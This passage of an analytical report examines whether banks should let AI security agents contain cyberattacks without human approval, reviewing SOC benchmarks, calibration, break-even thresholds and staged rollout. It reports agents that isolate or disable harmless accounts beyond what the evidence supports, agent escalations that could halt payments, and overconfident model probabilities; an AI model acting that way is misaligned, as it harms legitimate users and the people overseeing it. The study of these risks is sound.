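Even if all three premises hold and a bank has to contain some attacks before anyone can approve the action, a playbook can do that as fast as an agent, and usually faster. A rule that blocks logins from unfamiliar machines takes effect as soon as one tries to log in, whereas an agent has to look up information and wait for a language model to respond. Jagtap's own agent would act on "pre-ordained triggers", which is close to the definition of a playbook.

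Speed is an argument for automation in general, but an advocate of agents also has to show that some attacks fall outside any playbook.

Zero Energy is good evidence that such attacks are possible. AISI gave the models a goal and no instructions for reaching it. The models designed experiments to test their own hypotheses about the network's defences, built or repaired their own tools, and found routes that AISI had not put there. Defenders cannot write playbooks for techniques that are still unknown.

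But a playbook can respond to what an intruder does after getting in. Someone who enters through an unknown flaw may still have to log in from an unfamiliar machine, open a store of passwords or send a payment, and a rule can flag each of these. In the 2 p.m. case, a rule about unfamiliar machines would flag the login whether the intruder had tricked an engineer or invented a new attack on the login system.

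Playbooks do worse when the right response depends on a combination of facts that nobody considered when writing them. For example, the unfamiliar machine may belong to the bank's backup site, which would explain the login, but a second account on it has just started reading payment files. Or the bank may block one account, and the intruder then switches to a method that no rule covers. An agent could follow the new evidence and change its response.

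Even then, the agent could investigate and leave the decision to a person. It needs authority to act alone only if no playbook covers the attack and serious harm would come before someone on duty could approve a response. Attacks that meet both conditions are much rarer than attacks that unfold in minutes, and neither breakout times nor AISI's test networks measure how many there are.

Official advice mostly calls for speed but not autonomy. Haigh urged organisations to fix flaws within hours, monitor continuously, and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, none of which requires an agent to act alone. Crisanto and colleagues call for human approval of high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. The ESRB describes the choice most directly. It says in a footnote that an institution can either accept that attackers will have more time inside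 its systems or allow an immediate automated response that puts its operations at risk. The ESRB doesn't recommend one over the other.

### When attack and defence both outrun people

Adrian and colleagues accept much of the speed argument. They want defenders to meet machine-speed attacks with "machine-speed defense" and strong human oversight. But they also list "machine-speed attack–defense dynamics that outpace human response" among the ways AI could increase risk across the whole financial system. They give no example of this happening in a bank.

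In the 2 p.m. case, the bank's agent might disable the service account, only for the intruder's agent to move to a backup account. The bank's agent then disables that account too, and isolates the server when a third login appears. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but within a few minutes the bank can no longer send any payments. The manager who would have objected hasn't finished reading the first alert by then.

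Other banks may use the same security product. If similar logins appear on their networks, their agents could respond the same way, and several large banks would stop sending payments at about the same time. Banks counting on that money would begin to run short before anyone knew whether the attackers or the defences had stopped the payments.

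## What independent tests show about agents' detection and response

Before letting an agent disable payment accounts, a bank needs to know how often the agent would choose the right response and how often it would stop something that should have kept running. The best-documented public tests mostly measure whether a language model can recognise an attack or explain what happened in one, which is easier to score.

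There is less evidence about these agents than the marketing suggests. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied practitioners' discussions on Reddit because vendors were promoting autonomous SOC tools while researchers still knew little about how security staff used them. Some of the tests are also not fully independent. Microsoft staff wrote one of the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) described below, and staff of Meta and CrowdStrike wrote another. These benchmarks are still better evidence than the same companies' accuracy claims, because their authors explain the tasks and scoring in enough detail for others to find mistakes. A Microsoft group found a bug in the Meta and CrowdStrike benchmark, and its authors then corrected their results.

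### Recognising attacks and sorting alerts

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests whether models understand the material that analysts read. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek answered 609 multiple-choice questions about records of what malicious programs did in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could do no harm. The models got 23% to 34% right. They also answered 588 questions on 45 published reports about attackers and their methods. They scored 43% to 53% when they read the reports as images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they read them as text.

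Strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A question could have several correct options, and a model earned credit only if it chose all of them and no others, so finding three of four counted as a failure. Random guessing would have scored under 1% on the malware questions and under 2% on the others. Deason and colleagues compare the models with guessing and with each other, not with analysts, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better. The researchers were surprised that models that reason at length before answering gained much less here than they do in mathematics and coding.

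Microsoft's benchmark is closer to a day's work in a SOC. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *CTI-REALM*, carried out attacks on Linux machines and on Microsoft's cloud and kept the logs, which also contained harmless activity. In each of 50 tasks, an agent received a description of an attack. It had to find the relevant report in a library of 37, search the logs, and write a rule that would detect the attack. The total score has two parts:

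score = intermediate steps (up to 0.35) + finished rules (up to 0.65)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637, the highest of 16 model configurations. It earned about 76% of the points for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report and the right logs, and 57% of the points for the finished rules, so the score is not the share of attacks it caught. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 82% for the steps and 52% for the rules. With only 50 tasks, the difference between the two models is too small to rank them, but both did worse on the finished rules than on the intermediate steps.

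Chakraborty and colleagues judged the rules partly by their F1 score, which combines the share of a rule's alarms that are correct with the share of malicious events it catches, so a rule that flags everything scores badly. GPT-5-Mini graded other aspects of the rules' quality, even though it was one of the models being tested. Security researchers reviewed a sample of its grades and agreed with them.

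A middling score is tolerable for an agent that writes detection rules, because a person can read each rule and test it on last month's logs before anyone switches it on. A rule that passes can then trigger an ordinary playbook. The same error rate would be much more serious in an agent that disables accounts without prior review.

Agents do worse when nobody tells them what to look for. Shahriar and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which Chona and co-workers gave agents raw Windows logs and asked them to find when the malicious events happened, without hints. The leading models failed badly. An agent in a security operations center usually starts from an alert, which gives it more help than Chona's agents had but less than Chakraborty's agents, which received a written description of the attack.

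Some of the more impressive results in this field cover narrower tasks than they seem to. Shahriar and colleagues credit LLMCloudHunter, a tool that turns threat reports into detection rules for cloud systems, with 92% precision. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, that figure is for extracting from the reports the API calls, or requests, that programs send to a cloud service. A tool can extract these calls accurately and still write rules that raise many false alarms.

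The survey also covers triage systems that work directly on alerts. One, CORTEX, uses separate agents to analyse behaviour, collect evidence and reach a verdict, and it reduced false alerts more than a single agent did. That comparison helps a designer choose between agents, but a bank would also want to know whether CORTEX beats the bank's existing filtering rules.

### Investigating an incident

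*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of language models in a working security operations centre (SOC). It analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems around the clock, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Commands were the subject of 31% of the queries, and analysts often pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day to more than thirty, although 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only occasionally.

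Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts treated GPT-4 as an aid and kept the important decisions for themselves, but the analysts had little choice. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, so it couldn't look up alerts or act on them, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The study is good evidence of what analysts want from a chatbot, but we can infer little from it about how they would use an agent with tools. It also doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right, because Singh and colleagues studied the analysts' questions without grading the answers.

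Later work relies heavily on the same study of 45 analysts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites it to support the view that practitioners consistently see AI as augmenting their work, not as autonomous. Shahriar and colleagues cite it for a similar point. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey that grades the strength of its evidence, is more careful and marks the study as a preprint from a single organisation.

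Trials suggest that models save analysts time. The same graded survey includes an experiment with HuntGPT, which combines a conventional attack detector with a language model that explains the detector's findings. Investigation time fell by 37%, but the experiment was small and dates from 2023. Deason and colleagues mention a 2024 laboratory study by Oniagbi in which a model sped up the first stage of triage and reduced analysts' mental load, though it worked better as an assistant than on its own.

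Accuracy is a bigger concern when the model works alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on an earlier study of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote by itself often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the analysts spent less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

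This finding also makes human approval a weaker safeguard. In the 2 p.m. case, the manager who must approve disabling the service account may have time to read only the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out that one of the bank's engineers set up the unfamiliar machine that morning, the manager will probably approve the action. The bank would then have a record of human approval for a decision determined by the agent's omission.

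Practitioners seem to recognise this danger. SOC staff have long complained about false positives. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 people in a range of SOC roles said that as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about real attacks that everyone misses because they trusted the model. The interviews record perceptions and can't show how often such misses happen.

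Agents can also do well on complete investigations. Shahriar and colleagues describe CyberSleuth, which investigates attacks using recorded network traffic and application logs. In most incidents, it identified the exact flaw the attacker had used, and experts rated its reports as complete, useful and coherent.

*IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a harder test of this kind, shows how small errors add up. It used 12 compromised practice machines from three training platforms. Three security experts helped divide the work into 130 sub-tasks, which covered finding clues, analysing them, and handling and recovering from the incident. A model decided what to do, and a person typed in its commands without adding any judgement.

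| Model | Sub-tasks completed, of 130 | Whole incidents completed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 (58%) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 (65%) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 (72%) | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 (83%) | 5 |
| o1 | 113 (87%) | 5 |

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, o1 completed 87% of sub-tasks but only five of the twelve incidents, because an incident counted as complete only if the model completed every sub-task in it. Incidents had about 11 sub-tasks on average. If o1 had an independent 87% chance on each one, it would complete about 22% of incidents (0.87^11), or two or three of the twelve. It did better than that, presumably because its mistakes were concentrated in certain incidents.

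Lin and colleagues traced 74 of the five models' 174 failures to a wrong strategy, the most common cause, compared with 30 to wrong commands and 24 to overlooking key information. To address this, their own system, IRCopilot, divides the work among four sessions of a model, one each for planning, writing commands, analysing the results and checking for errors. With o1, it completed 1.14 times as many sub-tasks as o1 alone, which would be nearly all of them. However, they designed the system after studying the failures on this benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other incidents. They also tried it on five real attacks and report that it found the critical traces the attackers had left.

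### Choosing and carrying out a response

*OpenSec* (2026) comes closest to measuring what the bank needs to know. It gave four leading models of the time a set of containment tools and recorded which tools they used, on which targets, and after how much investigation. It counted wrong containment separately from right containment.

Suppose an agent isolates the laptop that an intruder controls, then disables the accounts of two employees unconnected to the attack. *OpenSec* counts this run towards both the containment rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent took action, and the false positive rate, which is the share with at least one wrong containment. The run's "blast radius" is two, because the agent took two wrong actions for one right one. *OpenSec* also measures the share of containment actions that the agent took only after fetching trusted evidence about that particular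 machine or account.

When the models acted, all four correctly identified the real threat. *OpenSec* locates their weakness "in restraint, not detection". A model could find the attacker and still contain things it should have left alone, and a triage test would have given that model a perfect score.

The models' instructions listed every containment tool, with examples of how to use each one, which may have made the models too quick to use them. But an agent in a real SOC would also need to know what tools it has. If the instructions are the main cause, a developer may be able to reduce the problem by requiring the agent to gather evidence about each target before acting on it.

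Much of the other work on response describes a design and gives only a very limited demonstration of it. *AgentSOC*, the prototype from the stolen-account example, is typical. Roy and Singh write that their results demonstrate "safer containment strategies", but they worked through only one incident, in a dry run, and based the business impact scores on simplified rules of thumb. They started with a sample of 5,000 real login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

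A dry run can't show whether isolating the workstation would have stopped the intruder or what work it would have interrupted, so the prototype's ratings for containment and business impact are untested estimates. Roy and Singh acknowledge most of these limits. Kebande makes a stronger claim with less evidence, saying that a framework that has not been built can significantly reduce response times.

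Such designs may be sensible. To show that one of them contains attacks safely, researchers would have to run it through many incidents, including false alarms, and record what each action stopped and what it broke. They would not need a live network to do this. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system by Yang and co-workers that tests cloud security fixes on a copy of the customer's environment, then applies only the verified steps to the real one.

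Research on patching offers a better model for testing responses. A patch has to close the flaw without breaking the program, and some researchers now check for both. Shahriar and colleagues report that even the best repair agents had low success rates on a large set of real flaws when their patches had to pass both security and functional tests. In another study, researchers repeated the original attack against each patch and found serious weaknesses in models that had looked good on shallower measures. An equivalent test of containment would check that the intruder had lost access and that genuine payments were still going out.

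### Scores from older models

Most of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced. The eSentire analysts used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The newest models in Lin's comparison date from 2024, and Deason and colleagues finished their research before Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out. Chakraborty's results are more recent but also predate the GPT-6 models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network.

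In Lin's table, GPT-4 completed one incident and o1 completed five. A current model might complete all twelve and do far better than 34% on the malware questions, so the older numbers don't show the limit of what agents can do now.

Newer models aren't always better at defensive work, though. On Chakraborty's benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.572 at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 scored 0.513, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.572. All three scored lower at high effort, possibly because they reconsidered searches that were already working. A bank therefore can't assume that a model with better general scores or longer reasoning will be better at defending its network.

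### Why a triage score does not predict a good response

If an agent examines the 2 p.m. login and correctly concludes that an intruder has stolen the service account's credentials, it could disable the account, restrict it to its usual server or keep watching. These choices would affect the bank's payments very differently, but a triage test would give the agent the same score for any of them.

On CAIBench, a benchmark cited by Chakraborty and colleagues, models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in scenarios with several steps and an adversary. Even those scenarios don't cover everything that makes a response good or bad.

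Tests seldom penalize an agent for disrupting legitimate work. Deason's models only answered questions, so they had nothing to disrupt, and Lin's earned credit for each sub-task they completed. On Chakraborty's benchmark, a false alarm lowers the score by the same amount whether the harmless event took place on a spare laptop or on a server that thousands of customers depend on. Even *OpenSec*'s blast radius counts actions without weighting them by how much they disrupt. Wrongly isolating a trainee's laptop would add one to the count, and so would wrongly isolating the message-release server, which could stop a bank's payments for the afternoon.

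Attackers in these tests also tend not to react to the defender. The AI Security Institute's test networks had a live attacker but nobody responding to it. In Deason's and Chakraborty's benchmarks, models study recordings of attacks that are already over. A recorded intruder won't switch to a backup account when the agent disables the first one, or hurry to send a fraudulent payment after noticing that the bank has reacted. How well a response works may depend mostly on what the intruder does next, which a recording can't show.

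The tests also differ from real SOCs in how many cases are harmless. Roy and Singh cite surveys that put large SOCs at more than 100,000 alerts a day, and research in which over 70% of alerts were false positives or low priority. By contrast, every program in Deason's sandbox was malicious, and an intruder had been inside every one of Lin's machines. Chakraborty's logs did include ordinary activity, but each task still had an attack to find. An agent that assumes every case is an attack loses little under those conditions, but in a real SOC it would spend much of the day isolating healthy machines.

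Better tests of response will be hard to build, partly because experts may not agree on the right answer. Deason and colleagues want to add incident response and triage to their benchmark, but they note that analysts' priorities are subjective and depend on the business. A bank might reasonably cut off its message-release server at seven in the morning, but doing so an hour before the end of the settlement day could be ruinous. Deason and colleagues expect that organisations will still want to build internal tests from their own data. A payment operator's tests would have to include the settlement timetable and each machine's role in it.

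## How confident a system must be before it may act

An agent that examines a suspicious login will rarely be certain that an intruder is behind it. Whether it should disable the account depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm would come from locking out a legitimate user or leaving an intruder in. A bank can calculate the lowest probability of an attack that justifies disabling the account, but it is much harder to establish that the agent's probability estimates are accurate.

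### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let C be the cost of disabling the account when the login was harmless. Let G be the loss the bank avoids by acting on a real attack now instead of waiting for a person.

If the system acts, it saves G with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. On average, acting therefore beats waiting when

pG > (1 − p)C

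Moving every term with p to the left gives p(C + G) > C, and so

p > C / (C + G)

If C and G are equal, the system should act whenever an attack is more likely than not. For example, if wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $500 in lost working time, and isolating it an hour earlier in a real attack saves $50,000, the threshold is 500/50,500, or about 1%. The system should then isolate the laptop even when the alarm is 98% likely to be false.

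Wrongly disabling the service account would stop the bank's payments and might cost $20 million. If acting at once would save $5 million in a real attack, the threshold for acting is 20/(20 + 5), or 80% confidence that the attack is real.

G is easy to overstate because it covers only the loss that occurs while the bank waits for a person, not the whole loss from the attack. Even when the attack is real, disabling the account also stops genuine payments, and the bank has to subtract the harm from that disruption from G. If nothing is left, no probability of an attack is high enough to justify acting before the person answers.

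The threshold therefore depends on staffing. If someone with authority answers within a few minutes, an intruder has less time to send money out, so G might fall to $200,000 and the threshold would rise to about 99%.

| Illustrative case | C | G | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Disable the service account, person answers late | $20 million | $5 million | 80% |
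| Disable the service account, person answers quickly | $20 million | $200,000 | 99% |

A bank can also lower the threshold by choosing a milder action, such as restricting the account to its usual server. If a wrong restriction cost $1 million and a correct one still saved $5 million, the system could act at about 17% confidence.

C and G will be rough estimates, but the bank doesn't need them to be exact. In the 80% case, halving C lowers the threshold to 67% and doubling it raises the threshold to 89%. The formula's use of averages is a more serious problem. A bank that could not survive a single afternoon of very heavy losses, or whose outage would mostly hurt other banks, should use a larger C than it would calculate from its own accounts.

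*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether an alert should go to an analyst or be closed. It weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a needless investigation, which gives a threshold of about 9%. That is reasonable for triage, where a false positive wastes some of an analyst's time, but far too low for disabling the service account, where the wrong action does four times as much harm as the right one prevents.

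Some designs leave out the probability that an attack is happening. In Roy and Singh's formula, isolating a machine gets the same score whether the evidence of an attack is strong or weak.

### Why most alarms are false

In the formula, p is the probability of an attack, given an alarm. It is usually much lower than people expect because real attacks make up such a small share of all events, known as the base rate.

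Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attack events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

Acting on every alarm saves more than it costs, on average, if the detector's precision is above the threshold. With the laptop figures, this detector would roughly break even. Each day, a thousand wrong isolations at $500 each would cost $500,000, and 9.9 correct ones would save $495,000. In practice, cutting off a thousand employees every day would cost a company much more than $500 per employee.

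The same detector is far too imprecise for the service account. To reach 80% precision, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 400,000 harmless events. To reach 99%, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in ten million, 10,000 times lower than its actual rate of 0.1%.

Judging an alarm without considering how rare attacks are is an example of what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day, where two intrusions a day each leave traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught all of those traces, a third of its alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors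 could achieve a rate of one in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the attacks. He also noted earlier proposals to let detection systems respond unsupervised, and said that much more research was needed before anyone could do so.

Ignoring alarms isn't a solution either, since a detector is useless if nobody acts on it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies based on waiting times instead of an immediate response to every signal. An agent can use the wait to investigate, which is the best way to address the problem Axelsson calculated.

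The amount of evidence the agent needs follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is in an attack

If an alarm has a 1% chance of being a real attack, the odds are 1 to 99. To be 80% confident that the attack is real, or odds of 4 to 1, the agent needs evidence that is about 400 times more likely to appear in an attack than in a harmless case. To be 99% confident, it needs evidence that is nearly 10,000 times more likely.

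In the 2 p.m. case, the agent might find no record of a planned change. Suppose the bank's engineers forget to record one change in twenty, and an intruder never leaves such a record. A missing record is then 20 times as likely in an attack as in a legitimate change, and it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 17%. A second check of the same strength would raise it to about 80%, but only if the two findings are independent. If the engineer who forgot to record the change also forgot to register the new machine, the second finding adds almost no evidence.

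Detection software can also raise the base rate by filtering events before an agent sees them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. The company's detection software reduced 422,509 events a day to 85 alerts, and a language model examined only those. When the system was allowed to contain attacks automatically, it took 16 actions a day, two of which were against harmless activity. Its precision was therefore about 88%, which meets the 80% threshold but not the 99% one.

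Canale's simulation had 35 to 49 attacks a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real company of that size would face. With fewer attacks and the same amount of harmless activity, a larger share of the system's actions would be mistakes. Automatic containment was faster than having a person review every alert, taking a median of 8.9 minutes instead of 28.7, but it contained only 17 attacks compared with 32.

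### Whether a stated 90% means 90%

To apply a threshold, the bank needs the system's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. For example, about 90% of the alerts it rates as 90% likely to be attacks should turn out to be attacks.

A team can measure a system's calibration by grouping past alerts by stated confidence and finding the share of real attacks in each group. A reliability diagram plots that share against the stated confidence, and a calibrated system follows the diagonal. If the system gave 200 alerts a 90% probability of being attacks and 150 of them (75%) were, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

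Another common measure is the Brier score. For each alert, the team subtracts the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless event) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Besides being calibrated, a system must give attacks higher probabilities than harmless events. If 1% of alarms are real, a system that gives every alarm a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which alarms are real. For the service account, the system's probabilities must also be accurate at the top of the scale, where the difference between 95% and 99% determines whether it should act. A team needs hundreds of alerts in that range to tell 95% from 99%.

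Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model by asking for one or by reading the probability the model assigns to its answer. Recent studies give good reasons to distrust both methods.

Canale asked two of Google's Gemini models for their confidence in each verdict. One had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than a system that always answers 50%, and the other scored 0.18. Canale also trained a smaller model on past alerts. Every trained version gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example had that value. The design allowed the model to close an alert only at 0.9 or above, so this rule stopped none of these versions. A separate rule provided the protection by sending high-risk alerts to analysts before they reached the model.

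Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, instruct their model to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. The instruction is sensible, but a bank would still have to check outcomes to learn whether verdicts given 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The instructions also warn the model that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. An overconfident mistake of that kind may never be discovered, in which case it would be missing from any measure of the model's calibration.

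*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found the same overconfidence in three models, which systematically overestimated how likely their own code was to be secure. Changing the randomness of their answers made little difference. The study uses the term "False Trust" for insecure code that a model rated at 0.8 or more, since such code would pass a review that relied on the model's confidence. Writing code is a different task from judging alerts, but a bank that lets an agent act above a fixed confidence level is relying on the same kind of check.

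The most realistic evidence comes from *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at CrowdStrike, trained a model on 388,336 alerts from Windows computers that analysts at a large security operations centre had labelled. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers "malicious" or "benign". The written reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the model gives its final answer a probability close to 100% whether it is right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this "pathologically overconfident".

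Training a second model solved much of the problem. The model learned to read the alert, the reasoning and the answer, and to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Without this training, it gave every answer nearly the same confidence, and no alert reached the confidence level that analysts wanted.

The analysts said they would let a system close alerts automatically if 98% of the closed ones were harmless. Khanna and colleagues set the cut-off to meet that target on two weeks of data, then tested it on the following week. Precision fell from 98.0% to 90.8%, so about nine in every hundred closed alerts were malicious instead of two. The researchers conclude that such a system needs continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

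Precision fell much less for alerts that the system confidently called malicious, which matter more for containment, from 99.0% to 98.9%. But this precision also depends on the share of alerts that are malicious. The results for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 61% were malicious. If the whole test week had the same mix, the system wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless alerts and caught 53% of malicious ones. At those rates, its precision would be about 37% if only 1% of alerts were malicious. A bank therefore can't assume that 99% precision measured on office computers will hold on a payment server that intruders hardly ever reach.

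The false-positive rate at a given cut-off can also change over time in simpler software. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of real files, set its cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and followed it for eleven months. The actual rate was 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones very well throughout, so a team that monitored only its ranking would have missed a sixfold rise in false positives.

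A team can correct miscalibrated probabilities by fitting an adjustment to past cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two conventional classifiers on a public set of network traffic. They report that using the corrected probabilities with a cost-based threshold reduced losses by orders of magnitude. However, part of their comparison was with a rule that escalated only alerts above 70%, which will do badly when a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. They also simulated the analysts' decisions. The adjustment is sound, but it will hold only while new alerts resemble those used to fit it.

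### How many clean decisions are enough

If an agent finishes its trial without a wrong containment, the bank still has to ask how high the true error rate could be given that result.

If the agent makes an error with probability e on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of no errors in n decisions is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the clean record:

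(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without it, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below 3%.

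| Error rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Time at 20 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |

A single error raises the number of decisions needed to show an error rate of at most one in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. The decisions must also be independent. If one faulty software update sets off 500 identical alerts and the agent handles them all correctly, the bank has learned little more than it would have from one alert.

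A short record without errors can be misleading, as Canale's experiments show. In three simulated worlds, the outcome of 25 attacks depended on the language model's verdict, and the model lost none of them. However, 25 correct decisions are consistent with an error rate of up to 11%, and in three new worlds the model lost four attacks. Canale concluded that the perfect score was a property of the first three worlds, not of the system.

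Some statisticians object to using these upper bounds in decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that trying to be conservative can backfire when the bound is used in a further calculation, and recommends openly using all the available information. The threshold formula needs the best estimate of a probability, not the worst plausible one. If a bank entered the worst case for every quantity, it would keep an agent off office laptops too, where acting is worthwhile even at very low probabilities. The bank should therefore use the bound to judge how much a trial has shown, and put its best estimates of C, G and p in the formula.

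Other information can justify a shorter trial. If the same agent has handled 50,000 similar alerts at comparable banks, a new customer can rely partly on that record. The vendor would have to show that the alerts were similar and that someone independent had checked the outcomes.

### Why a clean record goes out of date

Engineers met the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how to show that software meets requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least as long again without failing. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance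 of a billion more.

Strong prior beliefs could compensate for limited testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found that they would have to be extremely strong. Someone who wants to claim that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for a thousand, has to believe that claim almost from the start. Littlewood and Strigini also reviewed other grounds for confidence, such as good development methods and mathematical proof, and concluded that even combined, these would not be enough.

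A payment operator doesn't need an agent that fails only once in a billion hours, but two of the warnings about systems held to that standard also apply at much lower levels of reliability.

Fixing a software fault may introduce a new one, and "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. Replacing an agent's language model is a far larger change than fixing a fault, since it can alter the agent's behaviour on every alert. The old record then describes a system the bank no longer uses. If the vendor updates the model every three months and the agent makes 20 decisions a day, each version makes about 1,800 decisions before it is replaced. Even a perfect record over that period rules out only error rates above one in 600, so on this schedule the bank could never demonstrate a rate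 of one in 1,000 from its own experience.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a measure of a program's reliability applies only to the conditions in which it runs, and that nobody knew how to use a test under one set of conditions to predict reliability under another. The 3/n rule similarly assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, which an attacker can deliberately make untrue. If an agent fails on only one type of case in 10,000, an intruder who discovers that type can use it every time.

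Attackers with a new method don't even have to study the agent. Canale's full system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on (113 of 128), but only 17% of attacks of other types (14 of 81).

In simulation, a bank could run 300,000 practice decisions in days instead of 41 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper after 20 years, agree that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible. But they say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy. A simulated payment network will contain only the mistakes and attacks that its designers thought of. They also deny that their earlier paper set a universal limit on what tests can show, which is how some readers had understood it. What anyone can claim depends on the particular system and the evidence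 about it, and the claim should come with a stated level of confidence.

### From shadow mode to action

A bank can give an agent authority in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm. The bank should decide separately for each action and type of target, because an agent may earn permission to isolate office laptops before it has any track record with payment accounts.

The agent starts in shadow mode, where it records each action it would have taken and its confidence in that action, while people handle the alerts as before. The team later compares these records with what each incident turned out to be. Whoever classifies an incident should do so before seeing the agent's output, which could otherwise bias the classification used to judge the agent.

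Shadow mode produces plenty of evidence about false positives because harmless activity is abundant. Real attacks are scarce, so the team will have to stage some. It should count the staged attacks separately, because including them would make attacks seem more common than they are.

Roy and Singh's design also begins with dry runs, logs and a way to undo each action, but it doesn't set an error rate the agent must meet before it may act.

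In the approval stage, the bank sees for the first time what correct containments disrupt, which improves its estimate of C. It also learns how long analysts take to approve or reject a proposal, which it needs to estimate G. If approvals arrive within three minutes at any hour, G may be so small that the bank has no reason to let the system act without them. To check whether analysts examine the proposals, the bank can occasionally insert one it knows is wrong.

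The bank should begin the veto stage while staff are at their desks, and record unread warnings separately from those that somebody read and let pass. A veto may not be much use for the service account, because an intruder may send a payment within two minutes, before an analyst has had time to check whether an engineer has moved the software.

Only after these stages would the agent act at once and report afterwards. The bank could make each promotion depend on conditions like these:

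- The agent's record shows, with 95% confidence, that its precision for this action is above the threshold.
- Among the cases where its stated confidence was above the threshold, it was right at least as often as it claimed.
- The record comes from the version of the model, instructions and tools that the bank will actually use.
- Staff have reversed the action in a drill, within the time that the bank assumed when it estimated C.

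The first condition requires far more cases at higher thresholds. For office laptops, where the threshold is 1%, almost any competent agent will pass, and the practical limit is how many wrongly isolated laptops the help desk can reconnect in a day. For a threshold of 80%, the agent needs 14 correct containments in a row, because an agent with a precision of only 80% would manage that less than 5% of the time. For a threshold of 99%, it needs 299 in a row.

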